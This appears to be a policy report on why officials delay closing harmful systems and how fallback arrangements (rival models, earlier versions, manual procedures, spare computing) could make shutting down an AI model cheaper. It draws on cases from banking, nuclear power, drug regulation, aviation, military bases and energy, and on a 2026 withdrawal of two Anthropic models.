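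The FDIC tried to seize AmTrust, a savings bank in Cleveland, in January 2009. A local congressman and the mayor persuaded the Treasury and the White House to stop the seizure, and AmTrust stayed open for 11 more months. By then its equity had fallen by $667 million in a year, to $276 million. Its failure cost the insurance fund $2 billion, though the fund would have lost some of that even if the bank had been closed in January.

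### Lenient examiners and lobbying banks

Delays can also begin before anyone proposes a closure, if an examiner gives a weak bank a good rating. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used the legally fixed rotation between state and federal examiners, as Correia and colleagues later did to study failing banks. Its sample covered state banks with assets under $10 billion from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*.

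The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, and that state examiners partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. Because the study compares ratings of the same bank under the same rules, it is strong causal evidence that the choice of examiner matters. The reason is less certain, but state examiners seem to have given more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. The study found no support for the suspicion that they were lenient to get jobs at the banks later, so a ban on such jobs might do little to reduce this leniency.

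*Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2019) compared US banks that lobbied with banks that did not. Regulators were 44.7% less likely to begin enforcement against the lobbying banks, although these banks were riskier and performed worse. Banks may lobby because they expect enforcement, which would distort the comparison. Lambert tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a bank lobbies but should not otherwise affect enforcement. The result shows an effect of lobbying only if the factors meet that condition, which nobody can fully test.

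Even a causal effect would not prove that lobbying is harmful. A regulator with few examiners might learn something useful from lobbyists and turn its attention to other banks. The Cato Institute's *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, a brief based on Lambert's paper, considers regulatory capture the better explanation but accepts that information may play a part. If banks lobbied mainly to pass on good news about themselves, one would expect lobbying banks to be safer than other banks, but they were not.

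### The Davis-Besse reactor

In 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had most of the protections of a strong mandate. Its five members served staggered five-year terms, the president could dismiss them only for cause, and fees from the industry paid for most of its budget. Congress had also moved the promotion of nuclear power to another agency in the 1970s.

In early 2001, inspectors at one nuclear plant found dangerous cracks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the top of the reactor. A nozzle that broke off could let cooling water escape. In August, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or justify waiting longer. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order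 to shut the reactor down, then accepted a compromise that let it run until 16 February.

The inspection found cracked nozzles and, much worse, a hole about the size of a football that boric acid in the leaking water had eaten in the reactor's steel lid. In one place, only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure water. The reactor stayed shut for two years. Shutting down in December would not have avoided the repair, because the hole had been growing for a long time, but it would have ended the danger almost seven weeks earlier.

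The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that a desire to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy had largely driven the decision to let the reactor run past the deadline. The inspector general also found that the NRC seemed to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, although the law required only a lack of reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the criticism and maintained that the staff had judged on technical grounds that the reactor could operate safely until February.

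Both accounts have some support. The draft order concerned cracks, and the staff who made the decision did not know about the hole. FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections, and it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. An official can make a poor decision without yielding to pressure if the beneficiary controls the evidence.

But the NRC's technical judgement was weak even setting aside the missing information. In 2004 GAO found that the agency had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant and had underestimated the risk at Davis-Besse, though even its estimate was above the level it generally accepted. The NRC needed no threat from FirstEnergy to give the company's losses too much weight. Nobody had to dismiss a commissioner or cut the agency's budget, so the protections in its mandate did not apply.

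### Midodrine and Makena

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a medicine early if it improves a measurement, such as blood pressure, that probably predicts a benefit to patients. The manufacturer must then run further studies to confirm the benefit. If it does not, or if the studies fail, the FDA can withdraw the approval. The agency is part of the health department, and the president can dismiss its head at any time.

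The FDA approved midodrine in 1996 on the condition that its manufacturers later confirm its benefit to patients. The drug raises the blood pressure of people who feel faint when they stand, some of whom can barely leave their beds without it. In August 2010 the agency proposed withdrawing it because the manufacturers had still not confirmed that it helped patients in daily life. About 100,000 Americans had received a prescription the year before. Patients and doctors protested that few alternatives existed, and within weeks the FDA said midodrine would remain available while the agency worked with the manufacturers on new studies.

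The patients' pressure probably improved the decision. The FDA had no new evidence that midodrine did not work, and the patients had little to gain from exaggerating its value. They also told the agency how badly some of them would manage without the drug, which it had given too little weight. A small randomised trial that the manufacturer, Shire, published in 2016 supported them. Patients on midodrine lasted an average of about 27 minutes on a tilting table before they felt close to fainting, compared with 18 minutes on a placebo.

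The FDA's retreat, however, gave other companies reason to conclude that a drug with enough loyal patients was safe from withdrawal. Manufacturers had sold midodrine for 14 years without completing the studies they owed, and the FDA had backed down within a month the first time it tried to punish such a failure. A large fine for the missing studies would have punished the manufacturers without taking the drug away from patients.

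Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had previously had a premature baby. The FDA approved it in 2011 based on a trial with 463 women, in which it appeared to work well. In 2019 a trial with about 1,700 women found no benefit. Of the women who received the drug, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those who received a placebo, and the babies in the drug group were no healthier.

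In October 2019, an advisory committee voted nine to seven to recommend withdrawing Makena, and the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later. The manufacturer asked for a formal hearing, which did not take place until October 2022. A second committee then voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on sale. The FDA withdrew approval in April 2023, four years after the results of the larger trial became known.

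Some doctors and patients defended Makena, as did an advocacy group that the manufacturer helped to fund. One argument, which deserved attention, was that the drug might help a high-risk group that the larger trial had largely missed. Most women in that trial lived outside the United States, many in Russia and Ukraine, and had a lower risk of premature birth than the women in the first trial. But after the FDA found no good evidence that the drug helped the high-risk group, further delay mainly meant that more women received weekly injections that probably did nothing for them.

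Pressure was only one cause of that delay. The drug centre maintained its proposal, but the manufacturer had a legal right to the hearing and continued to sell the drug in the meantime. In December 2022, Congress replaced the formal hearing with a faster procedure and let the FDA require companies to begin the confirming study before approval. The power to require an earlier study is useful because it applies before patients depend on the medicine.

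In the disputes over midodrine and Makena, officials had to listen to people who feared losing a treatment. Midodrine patients pointed to a real loss, while the FDA could point only to missing evidence. For Makena, the agency had a large trial that found no benefit. An AI regulator could ask beneficiaries for comparable evidence, such as a comparison of hospitals with and without the system, instead of counting how many customers object.

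### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the model on 11 March, and the European regulator and others followed on 12 March, as Perez recounts. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said that day that it saw no basis for a grounding, and Boeing's chief executive called President Trump to defend the aircraft. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, the last of the major regulators to do so.

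The FAA said it had waited for data, and that new satellite tracking and crash-site evidence had linked the two accidents. That is a reasonable explanation for a two-day delay. The call from Boeing makes pressure plausible, but the call did not prevent the grounding. Foreign regulators also had less to lose, since Boeing was not based in their countries and they had not led the aircraft's certification. Grounding the aircraft cast doubt on the FAA's own earlier approval.

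The five months between the crashes are stronger evidence of forbearance. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the fault. The agency had told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while it waited for Boeing to change the software. The second crash came before the software was ready. The estimate was evidently not enough to make the FAA ground the aircraft, which it did only after the second crash and the decisions of other regulators.

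Once the FAA had acted, it was much firmer. The cause of the accidents was an automatic system that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Perez describes the remedy as new software, pilot training and fresh certification. The order set no date for a return to service and did not require the accident investigations to finish first, so the aircraft's return depended on whether Boeing had removed the danger. The FAA had used a similar approach in 2013 with the Boeing 787, which could fly again only after operators had modified its batteries.

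Boeing pressed for a quick return and repeatedly announced dates it could not meet. In December 2019 the head of the FAA told the company that its timetable was unrealistic. The agency lifted the grounding order in November 2020, after 20 months. The grounding was somewhat easier to maintain because American airlines had only about 70 of the aircraft in service when it began, and the pandemic later left them with more aircraft than they needed.

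### Closing military bases from one list

After the Cold War, the United States had more military bases than it needed. Congress knew that some had to close, but every base had a member who would defend its jobs. A 1977 law had also made closures so slow and open to challenge that the Pentagon closed no major base for about a decade.

Its solution was a temporary independent commission, first used in 1988. Under the version that Congress adopted in 1990, the process had four steps:

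1. The Pentagon proposed a list of closures, using criteria it had published in advance.
2. The commission held public hearings and could change the list where the Pentagon had departed substantially from the criteria.
3. The president accepted or rejected the whole list, and could send it back once for revision.
4. The closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution within 45 days rejecting the entire list.

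A member of Congress whose local base was on the closure list could vote against the list and tell voters so. But blocking the closure required majorities in both houses, where most members had just learned that their own bases were safe, and the president could veto the result. In 2005 a House vote to reject that year's list failed 85 to 324. The four rounds between 1988 and 1995 closed 97 major bases.

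The base closure commission let communities submit evidence about costs and military value. In 2005 it removed several large bases from the Pentagon's list, including a submarine base in Connecticut, after local officials and others challenged the reasons for closing them. Once the list was final, communities could not bargain over it with individual members of Congress.

Politicians found other ways to intervene. President Clinton accepted the 1995 list of base closures but promised to keep jobs at two large air force depots, in California and Texas, by giving the work to private contractors. Republicans accused him of seeking votes for the 1996 election, and the resulting distrust helped delay the next round until 2005. That round cost about $35 billion, while the Pentagon had estimated $21 billion, and Congress refused repeated requests for another in the following decade. The process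 protected each list well, but nothing in it shielded the decision to create a commission from political pressure.

The process would be difficult to copy for AI. It took months, so it would be useless in an emergency, and an authority would usually want to stop one system at a time. A yearly list of systems that had failed a safety test might work if most legislators had little connection with any of them. If the list included two or three models with users in every district, it would unite their defenders, as the Medicare formula united doctors.

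### What happens when nobody decides

| Case | If officials did nothing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | The reactor kept running | Shutdown almost seven weeks after the deadline |
| Midodrine | The drug stayed on sale | Withdrawal abandoned |
| Makena | The drug stayed on sale | Withdrawal after four years |
| 737 MAX before the grounding | The aircraft kept flying | Grounding after a second crash |
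| 737 MAX after the grounding | The aircraft stayed on the ground | Return after 20 months, with repairs |
| Military bases | The bases closed | Whole lists took effect |

Officials resisted pressure best when closure was the default. The FAA's handling of the Boeing 737 MAX is the clearest example, because the agency, the manufacturer and the fault were the same before and after the grounding order. Once the order was in place, Boeing had to show that the plane was safe, whereas previously someone had to show that it was too dangerous to fly. The second crash had also changed public opinion, so the shift in the burden of proof does not fully explain the FAA's firmness.

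Legal independence explains less of the pattern than one might expect. The NRC had much stronger protection than the FAA, yet it compromised over Davis-Besse, while the FAA kept the MAX grounded for 20 months. The NRC's protection may still have helped, since a weaker NRC might have let the reactor run until the end of March or later. But fixed terms and separate funding mainly protect officials from punishment. They do little when officials sympathise with the company, depend on its data or set the standard of proof too high.

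A second authority with less to lose can help with those problems. Federal examiners lowered ratings that state examiners had left unchanged, and foreign regulators made it harder for the FAA to keep waiting. Neither had to overrule the first authority to have an effect. Another country's regulator, or a protected testing body of the kind Congress could still try to create, might similarly expose an AI authority's reluctance to act.

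The law could also state how much proof a shutdown requires. At Davis-Besse, the legal standard for a shutdown was already a lack of reasonable assurance of safety, but the staff had no specific guidance on how to apply it. A stricter rule could require an AI authority to stop a system after a serious warning unless the authority explained in writing why it was confident that continued use was safe. The midodrine case is a reason to limit such a rule to evidence of danger, because also applying it to missing paperwork would sometimes take a useful system away from people who had done nothing wrong.

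## Fallback systems that make a single AI cheap to remove

Patients defended midodrine effectively because many had nothing else to take. If a good substitute had been widely available, the FDA could have withdrawn the drug and hurt hardly anyone except its manufacturers. The third design, the fallback system, applies this idea to AI.

### Four measures of a substitute

A hospital manager who calls a model irreplaceable may mean several different things, and an auditor could measure each of them:

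- **Time to switch:** how long the work stops before the fallback takes over.
- **Quality lost:** how much less a task is worth when the fallback does it.
- **Share of the load:** how much of the work, weighted by its value, the fallback can carry.
- **Common failure:** the chance that whatever stopped the first system also rules out the fallback.

These measures determine the removal cost S. Suppose a service worth v a day stops for T days. The fallback takes t days to start, carries a share k of the work and loses a fraction q of its value. With probability r, the fallback is unusable for the same reason as the original. The expected removal cost is then

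S = r·vT + (1 − r)·v[t + (T − t)(1 − k(1 − q))].

If the service is worth $2 million a day, a three-week stop with no fallback costs $42 million. A fallback that starts after one day, carries the whole load and does each task 5% less well reduces this to $4 million. If it took two days to start, the loss would be $5.9 million. With a one-day start but a 20% chance that the fallback fails along with the main system, the expected loss would be $11.6 million. A buyer who compares only speed and quality may therefore overlook the largest risk.

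### Rival models, earlier versions, in-house models and manual work

| Fallback | Time to switch | Quality lost | Share of the load | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's model | Minutes if the software already works with both, otherwise weeks or months | Often small, but behaviour differs | Depends on the rival's spare computing | Possible if the models share a flaw |
| An earlier version | Usually hours | Largest on long, difficult tasks | Nearly all | Likely if it has the same fault or the order covers the whole company |
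| A smaller model run in-house | Hours if already installed | Usually larger | Depends on the owner's hardware | Unlikely from an order to the first developer, possible from a shared flaw |
| A manual procedure | Minutes to days, depending on practice | Slower work | A defined minimum | Unlikely, unless staff need the AI to reach their records |

Switching to a rival's model usually takes more than changing a name in the software. *Total Recall*, the research firm Forrester's advice to companies after the June withdrawal, warns that models behave differently and that rerouting work between them requires redesign. It recommends testing the fallback in advance and listing every process that depends on one named model.

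An earlier version from the same developer is easier to substitute, and the developer can run it on the computers that the stopped model no longer needs. Anthropic was already doing this on a small scale when it released Fable 5, which passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8, according to aicentral's *Grounded*. Under Microsoft's 2022 internal AI standard, Perez notes, developers must describe their plan for returning to an earlier version and how long the change takes to reach every user.

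An in-house model protects its owner from a supplier's decisions. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, where neither its developer nor a government can easily cut off access (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, estimated that its open models were three to six months behind the leaders. It charged $3.48 per million tokens of output (tokens are small pieces of text), while Fable cost $50. But a hospital that ran a model itself would have to buy and maintain the hardware, and would probably choose a smaller model that made more mistakes.

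Manual work is the slowest fallback and the least likely to share the AI's faults. For example, pharmacists could check only the most dangerous drugs against a reference list. They would still need the patients' records, so Perez proposes that institutions keep offline copies and practise restoring them.

### How a fallback weakens the case for staying on

Triggers and independent agencies are meant to change how the decision is made. A fallback leaves the official's duties, sympathies and fear of blame unchanged, but reduces what beneficiaries can truthfully say they would lose. The manager of the hospital network can no longer warn of 300 cancelled operations a week if they can go ahead without the model.

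A fallback does not reduce the developer's loss in the same way, and may even increase it, because customers who have tried a substitute may not come back. A good fallback therefore divides the beneficiaries, since customers have less reason to join the developer's campaign against a shutdown. It also gives the developer a reason to make switching difficult, for instance by offering tools that work only with its own models.

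Even without regulation, customers also have a reason to pay for a fallback, because models sometimes fail or become too expensive. This design therefore has some support from customers that the other two lack.

### Two providers and a three-week stop

Suppose two companies, A and B, each run half of a national service that checks prescriptions. The service is worth $4 million a day and uses 100 units of computing, each costing $200,000 a year. Urgent checks use 40 of these units but provide 80% of the value. An authority stops A's model for three weeks. Moving A's work to B takes a day, and B does that work 5% less well than A did.

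| Arrangement | Spare computing | Yearly cost | Loss in the three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | None | None | $42 million |
| B puts all urgent checks first | None | None | About $17 million |
| Each company keeps 50 spare units | 100 units | $20 million | $4 million |

Both companies need spare computing capacity because nobody knows in advance which model will have to stop. Compared with having no plan, this capacity avoids a loss of $38 million per stop. Counting only that avoided loss, it is worth its cost if a stop happens more than about once every two years.

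Rationing is a better option because it requires no extra computers. B's 50 units are enough for every urgent check in the country, with 10 left over for other work. But B's customers would have to give up some of their own work to help A's customers, which would give them a reason to oppose the stop too. The companies would therefore need to write the rationing rule into their contracts beforehand.

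Spare computing may still be worth having because it affects whether the authority acts. Suppose the expected harm from leaving A's model on is $30 million. With no plan, the authority should leave the model on. With rationing, it should stop the model, but an authority that counts the removal cost twice will estimate the loss from removal at about $34 million and do nothing. With spare computing, the same authority will estimate that loss at $8 million and order the stop.

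The companies could reduce the yearly cost by renting out the spare units for work that can wait, such as research. If the rent covered 80% of the cost, together they would pay only $4 million a year.

### What customers did in June 2026

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an unplanned test of these fallbacks. Anthropic's other models remained available. Less than five hours after the order arrived, software that called either withdrawn model received an error message directing it to Opus 4.8, according to aicentral.

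The Next Web reported that developers who had been trying Fable went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to earlier Opus models, and that this was a significant downgrade for programming-heavy work. Anthropic had said at the launch that Fable's lead over its other models grew with the length and complexity of the task. People who left it to write software for hours therefore lost more than people who used it to draft emails, who probably lost little. An average figure for lost quality would hide this difference.

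*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% two weeks later. Its total traffic fell only about 5%, to 5.6 trillion tokens a week, still above the roughly 4.6 trillion in the week before the release. Many customers therefore probably switched to another Anthropic model, though the figures do not track individual customers.

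Models from the Chinese developer Z.ai rose to 6.7% of the traffic over the same two weeks. (The analysis puts their earlier share at zero, but its daily figures imply a little over 1%.) Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because Z.ai released a cheap new model days after the order. OpenRouter's users also seem unusually willing to switch. Tunguz (2025) cites OpenRouter's finding that most models lose 60% to 70% of their users within the first month.

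June was also an easy test because, Forrester judged, most companies had not yet built Fable into their products and the withdrawal was unlikely to have harmed them much. Some customers still complained about the lack of warning. Ashish Tandon, head of the security company Indusface, objected that a technology already in everyday use had disappeared within ninety minutes, according to Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*. A fallback that takes a day to start would not help customers during the first day of such a shutdown.

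### The federal order to stop using Claude

The US government had more trouble replacing Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Claude was then the only leading model on the military's classified networks, and people familiar with its use told reporters that replacing it would take months. The Pentagon separately designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which *Fable’s Return and Fallout* notes also stopped the department's partners from using its products. Those partners had to find substitutes too.

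OpenAI agreed to provide its models for classified work within hours of the order. But after a contract is signed, staff still have to put the model on a secure network, approve it, and rebuild the tools around it. A rival's model can therefore be a poor fallback for a particular customer even if it has been available to the public for years.

Litigation makes it hard to judge how long the replacement needed to take. A federal judge suspended the order in late March, about a month into the phase-out, and other courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's designation. An agency that expected Anthropic to win had little reason to hurry. Six months would also be too long if the model were dangerous. The government could wait because it objected to the company's restrictions on military use, not to a fault that might hurt someone the next day.

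### How many companies could switch

In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37% said their companies used five or more AI models, up from 29% a year earlier. But companies often use different models for different jobs, so one of the five can't necessarily replace another.

Companies also change suppliers much less often than they change models. Menlo Ventures, another investment firm, found in 2025 that 11% of its respondents had switched supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Menlo invests in Anthropic, and both surveys are more than a year old, so they are only a rough guide to the situation in late 2026.

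Agents seem harder to replace than chatbots. Companies told Andreessen Horowitz that they had become more reluctant to switch models after adapting their instructions and safeguards to one. An agent may take dozens of steps, and a small change in an early step can spoil the rest, whereas a slightly different answer from a chatbot rarely matters. Bratton reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that the dominance of Anthropic's programming agent was "proving hard to shake" despite complaints about its price.

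Loyal customers may prefer the product, so their loyalty doesn't prove that they are trapped. Bratton also reports that companies moved to Claude Code en masse between late 2025 and early 2026, so many were able to change tools within a few months. An authority could learn more by asking a sample of companies to run their agents on a second model for a day.

Some companies don't know which models they depend on. A hospital's scheduling software may use an AI model that the hospital never chose, and the software's supplier may have no substitute ready. Forrester advises companies to ask suppliers for a list of the models in each product and to check whether the suppliers have tested fallbacks.

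### Legal duties to keep a fallback

European banks have the most detailed duties, under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. Before a firm signs a contract for technology that supports a critical or important function, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. It also needs a documented and tested exit plan that identifies alternatives and explains how to move the work. These rules would probably cover an AI model that a bank used over the internet to approve payments.

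The Act requires the contract to include a transition period in which the supplier continues the service while the bank leaves. This is sensible protection if there is a commercial dispute or the supplier is in financial trouble. It may be useless in a shutdown, because the authority may have forbidden the supplier to continue, and even a bank with an excellent twelve-month exit plan could have no working system the next morning.

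American proposals require less. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the homeland security secretary would only have to consider requiring AI companies to be able to move work to "a backup system or an earlier version". The secretary would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. After an order, the company would have to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them, but the bill does not guarantee them advance notice.

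The bill also imposes duties on large AI companies but not on the hospitals or banks that rely on them. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points out that a sudden shutdown could endanger a customer's business if the customer had no backup system ready. Under the bill, customers would have to arrange and pay for that backup themselves.

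California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. Before shutting one down, a developer would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but the bill would not have required anyone to reduce that risk. A developer reluctant to act could have used this provision as a reason to wait.

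Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep essential services going while an AI system is unavailable. They would only have to provide a defined minimum, such as assessing urgent patients, authorising payments or maintaining the water supply. Separate rules for each sector would set that minimum. The authority would need a similar plan for itself, so it could work without the systems it might order to stop.

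American rules on health data, electricity and banking already require emergency plans, but Perez finds that none requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. The EU's AI Act says only that backup plans may be one way to make a high-risk system robust. The proposed duty would close this gap and apply before any emergency. If the required minimum covered too little, a shutdown would still be very disruptive, but if it covered nearly everything, organisations would have to pay for two complete systems.

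### Shared flaws and lost skills

A second model is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than they would by chance. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

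A hospital that replaced its prescription checker with a leading rival might therefore find that the new model missed the same drug combinations. Before relying on a fallback, the hospital could test it on the cases the first model got wrong, which would be more informative than comparing the two models' average scores.

People can also become worse at work they have handed to a machine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel) at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths that might become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and other changes, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall. But the study is a warning that a manual procedure may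 look adequate on paper after staff have lost the skill to carry it out.

Perez makes a related comparison with airlines, which do not build their aircraft but keep engineers who understand them. Organisations that use AI cannot inspect the models they buy, and depend much more than airlines do on what the developer tells them. Regular practice at working without the AI would preserve some independence. The twelve hospitals could switch off the prescription checker for one shift a month and record how many checks the pharmacists completed and how many errors they made.

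### Spare capacity that disappears

Unused computers are an obvious place for a company to save money. In the example of the two providers, B pays for spare capacity that it may never need and that mainly helps A's customers. Each company would prefer the other to pay. Demand for AI is also growing, so B could sell its spare capacity and still describe it as available in an emergency.

A regulator could deal with this by paying for the spare capacity, or by requiring it and testing it without warning. The test would have to move real work onto the spare units, because a statement that the capacity exists is easy to sign. It would also have to check what happens to customers who are renting those units. If these customers depend on the units, stopping A's model would shift the loss to them.

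### A danger that every leading model shares

Replacing one model with another does not reduce a danger that both share. If Anthropic was right that other models could produce the exploit behind the June order, directing customers to Opus 4.8 through an error message let them keep working but removed little of the danger the government had cited.

Even if officials were right that no other model matched Mythos in June, its lead may not last. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), argued that other leading models were probably a few months behind Fable, and open models less than a year. If he is right, removing a single model would give the authority some time to prepare but would not permanently reduce the risk.

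A good fallback can make a shutdown less useful. Suppose A's model has an expected harm of $30 million and its customers move to a rival that is half as dangerous. The shutdown then avoids only $15 million of harm, which is less than the removal cost of about $17 million under rationing, so the authority should leave A's model on. Making it easier for customers to switch may also move more of the danger to the rival. Open models are a particular problem because an authority cannot recall copies that thousands of organisations already run themselves.

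If the danger comes from an ability that the leading models share, the fallback has to lack that ability. It could be a much older model, a narrow program that only checks prescriptions, or a manual procedure, though each would probably do some of the work less well. The authority might also have to stop several leading models at once, which would leave companies that had planned to use each other's models without a fallback. A minimum service that needs no leading model would keep running, but it would be more expensive to maintain than a contract for a second leading model.

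## How substitutes have affected closures in energy, banking and telecoms

Officials who keep a harmful or costly operation running often say that nothing can replace it yet. This claim is hard to check for AI systems because authorities have rarely tried to remove one. Energy, banking and telecoms have longer records of attempted closures. In several cases a substitute eventually arrived or had existed all along, so we can judge whether officials faced a real constraint or were making an excuse.

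### Gas from Groningen

The Groningen field in the northern Netherlands, one of the largest gas fields in the world, began producing in 1963. As gas left the rock, the ground settled and old faults slipped. The resulting earthquakes were fairly weak but shallow, and they damaged tens of thousands of buildings. DutchNews.nl's *Damning report slams state, oil companies for Groningen gas failures* (2023) puts the field's total revenue at €428 billion, adjusted for inflation. The Dutch state was the main beneficiary and received more than €360 billion of this, while Shell and ExxonMobil shared €66 billion.

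An earthquake of magnitude 3.6, the strongest so far, struck the village of Huizinge in August 2012. The following January the mining regulator advised the government to reduce gas output as much and as quickly as was realistic. The regulator had no power to order a cut, and the minister commissioned a year of further studies instead. Output rose from about 48 billion cubic metres in 2012 to 54 billion in 2013, partly because of a cold spring.

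The government's main defence was that households needed this particular gas. Groningen gas is about 14% nitrogen, so it burns with less heat than most imported gas, and millions of boilers and cookers in the Netherlands and neighbouring countries could not safely use any other gas. The gas network company makes a substitute by extracting nitrogen from the air and mixing it into imported gas until the blend burns like Groningen's. Its existing plants at the time could not make enough to replace the whole field.

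By 2015 output had fallen to about 28 billion cubic metres, roughly half the 2013 level. Households did not run short of gas, even though no large new nitrogen plant had opened in the meantime. The government could therefore probably have made much of that cut two years earlier, which suggests that the defence was partly an excuse.

Closing the field completely was harder. After another damaging earthquake in January 2018, the government decided to end production by 2030 and build a large nitrogen plant at Zuidbroek, which it had considered and put off earlier in the decade. In 2019 it brought the target forward to 2022, counting on the plant and more use of underground storage. Gas Outlook describes several delays to the plant, the conversion of another storage site to Groningen-quality gas, and the arrival of two floating terminals for liquefied gas in September 2022.

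These substitutes helped the government to keep Groningen's output at the minimum when Russia cut its gas deliveries to Europe that year. Prices briefly rose to more than ten times their usual level, and politicians at home and abroad suggested pumping more from the field. Regular production stopped on 1 October 2023. A few wells stayed available for extreme cold, and the operator briefly prepared them for use in January 2024. In April the Senate postponed its vote on permanent closure because some members wanted to keep the field as a reserve, then approved the law two weeks later.

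A parliamentary inquiry had reported in February 2023, after 69 public hearings. The University of Groningen's *Gaswinning in Groningen opkrabbelen na een fiasco* (2023) describes it as the most comprehensive in Dutch history. The inquiry concluded that the authorities had "structurally ignored" the interests of Groningen's people, according to The Independent's *Inquiry issues damning report into Dutch gas drilling*. The government responded by promising the region €22 billion over thirty years.

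The Zuidbroek plant was expected to cost about €500 million, roughly one seven-hundredth of what the state had earned from the field, so money was a poor reason for the delay. The problem was that the state profited most from the gas and also decided when to build the substitute. A beneficiary in that position can leave the substitute unbuilt and then cite its absence as a reason not to close.

### Diablo Canyon

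California's last nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon, supplies up to 9% of the state's electricity. In 2016 its owner, Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), agreed to close both reactors by 2025 and replace their 2.2 gigawatts with wind, solar, batteries and lower consumption, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California planned a nuclear exit. Now it's reconsidering* (2026). The state had nine years to prepare but did not order utilities to buy specific replacement capacity until 2021.

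Rolling blackouts hit California in August 2020, and heatwaves threatened more in the next two summers. Supply problems were delaying new solar farms and batteries. In 2022 state officials forecast a shortfall of about 1,800 megawatts for 2025, and the legislature extended the plant's life to 2030. The state also offered PG&E a forgivable loan of $1.4 billion, partly to pay for repairs the company had stopped planning because it expected to close the plant. Announcing a closure can therefore make the old system less reliable before the new one is ready.

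The shortage in 2022 appears to have been real, but it may not last. John Laird, the state senator whose district includes the Diablo Canyon plant, told a local radio station that the need was genuine then but would be weaker by 2030 (Hanna, 2026, *Senator Laird ‘not totally surprised’ by Diablo Canyon extension delay*). California had more than 15,000 megawatts of batteries by 2025, up from about 500 in 2020. But most can run for only about four hours, while a reactor runs day and night, and the state expects demand to grow by half by 2045.

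Supporters now want the plant to run until 2045, for which it received a federal licence in April 2026. Nearly fifty groups have joined their coalition, including unions, chambers of commerce and the county government. Governor Gavin Newsom left the decision to his successor. The two sides' estimates of the cost look incompatible:

- The American Nuclear Society (2026) cites an analysis by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that running the plant until 2045 would save customers between $7.6 billion and more than $20 billion.
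- John Geesman, a former state energy commissioner, calculates that the plant has cost $1.7 billion more than it earned since November 2024, according to Santa Barbara Independent's *Environmental Orgs Sound Alarm on Extending Diablo Canyon’s Operations into 2045* (2026).

Both could be right because they compare the plant's costs with different things. Geesman uses what its electricity earns, whereas the other estimate uses the cost of the clean power stations California would otherwise build. If the state would have to build those stations once the plant closed, keeping it open may be cheaper even while it loses money. The estimated savings range widely because they depend heavily on which substitutes the state would choose.

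### A coal plant with its replacement ready

The J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan had a better-prepared substitute. Its owner, Consumers Energy, proposed in 2021 to retire the coal plant on 31 May 2025, mainly to save money. The regional grid operator, MISO, found in March 2022 that this would not make the grid unreliable, and state regulators approved the plan three months later, after a year of hearings. *Request for Intervention, Rehearing, and Stay* (Nessel, 2026), a legal challenge by Michigan's attorney general, lists the replacements. Its figures count only the capacity that MISO expects to rely on.

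| Change planned by mid-2025 | Dependable capacity in megawatts |
|---|---|
| Campbell closes | −1,346 |
| Covert, a gas plant, joins Michigan's part of the grid | +1,114 |
| New solar | +250 |
| Measures to reduce demand | +94 |
| Net change, with other additions | At least +127 |

One weakness is that Covert was already supplying the neighbouring grid, so its purchase moved capacity into Michigan's zone without adding any to the country. Consumers Energy also kept two older generators at another site, totalling 784 megawatts, which it had planned to close in 2023.

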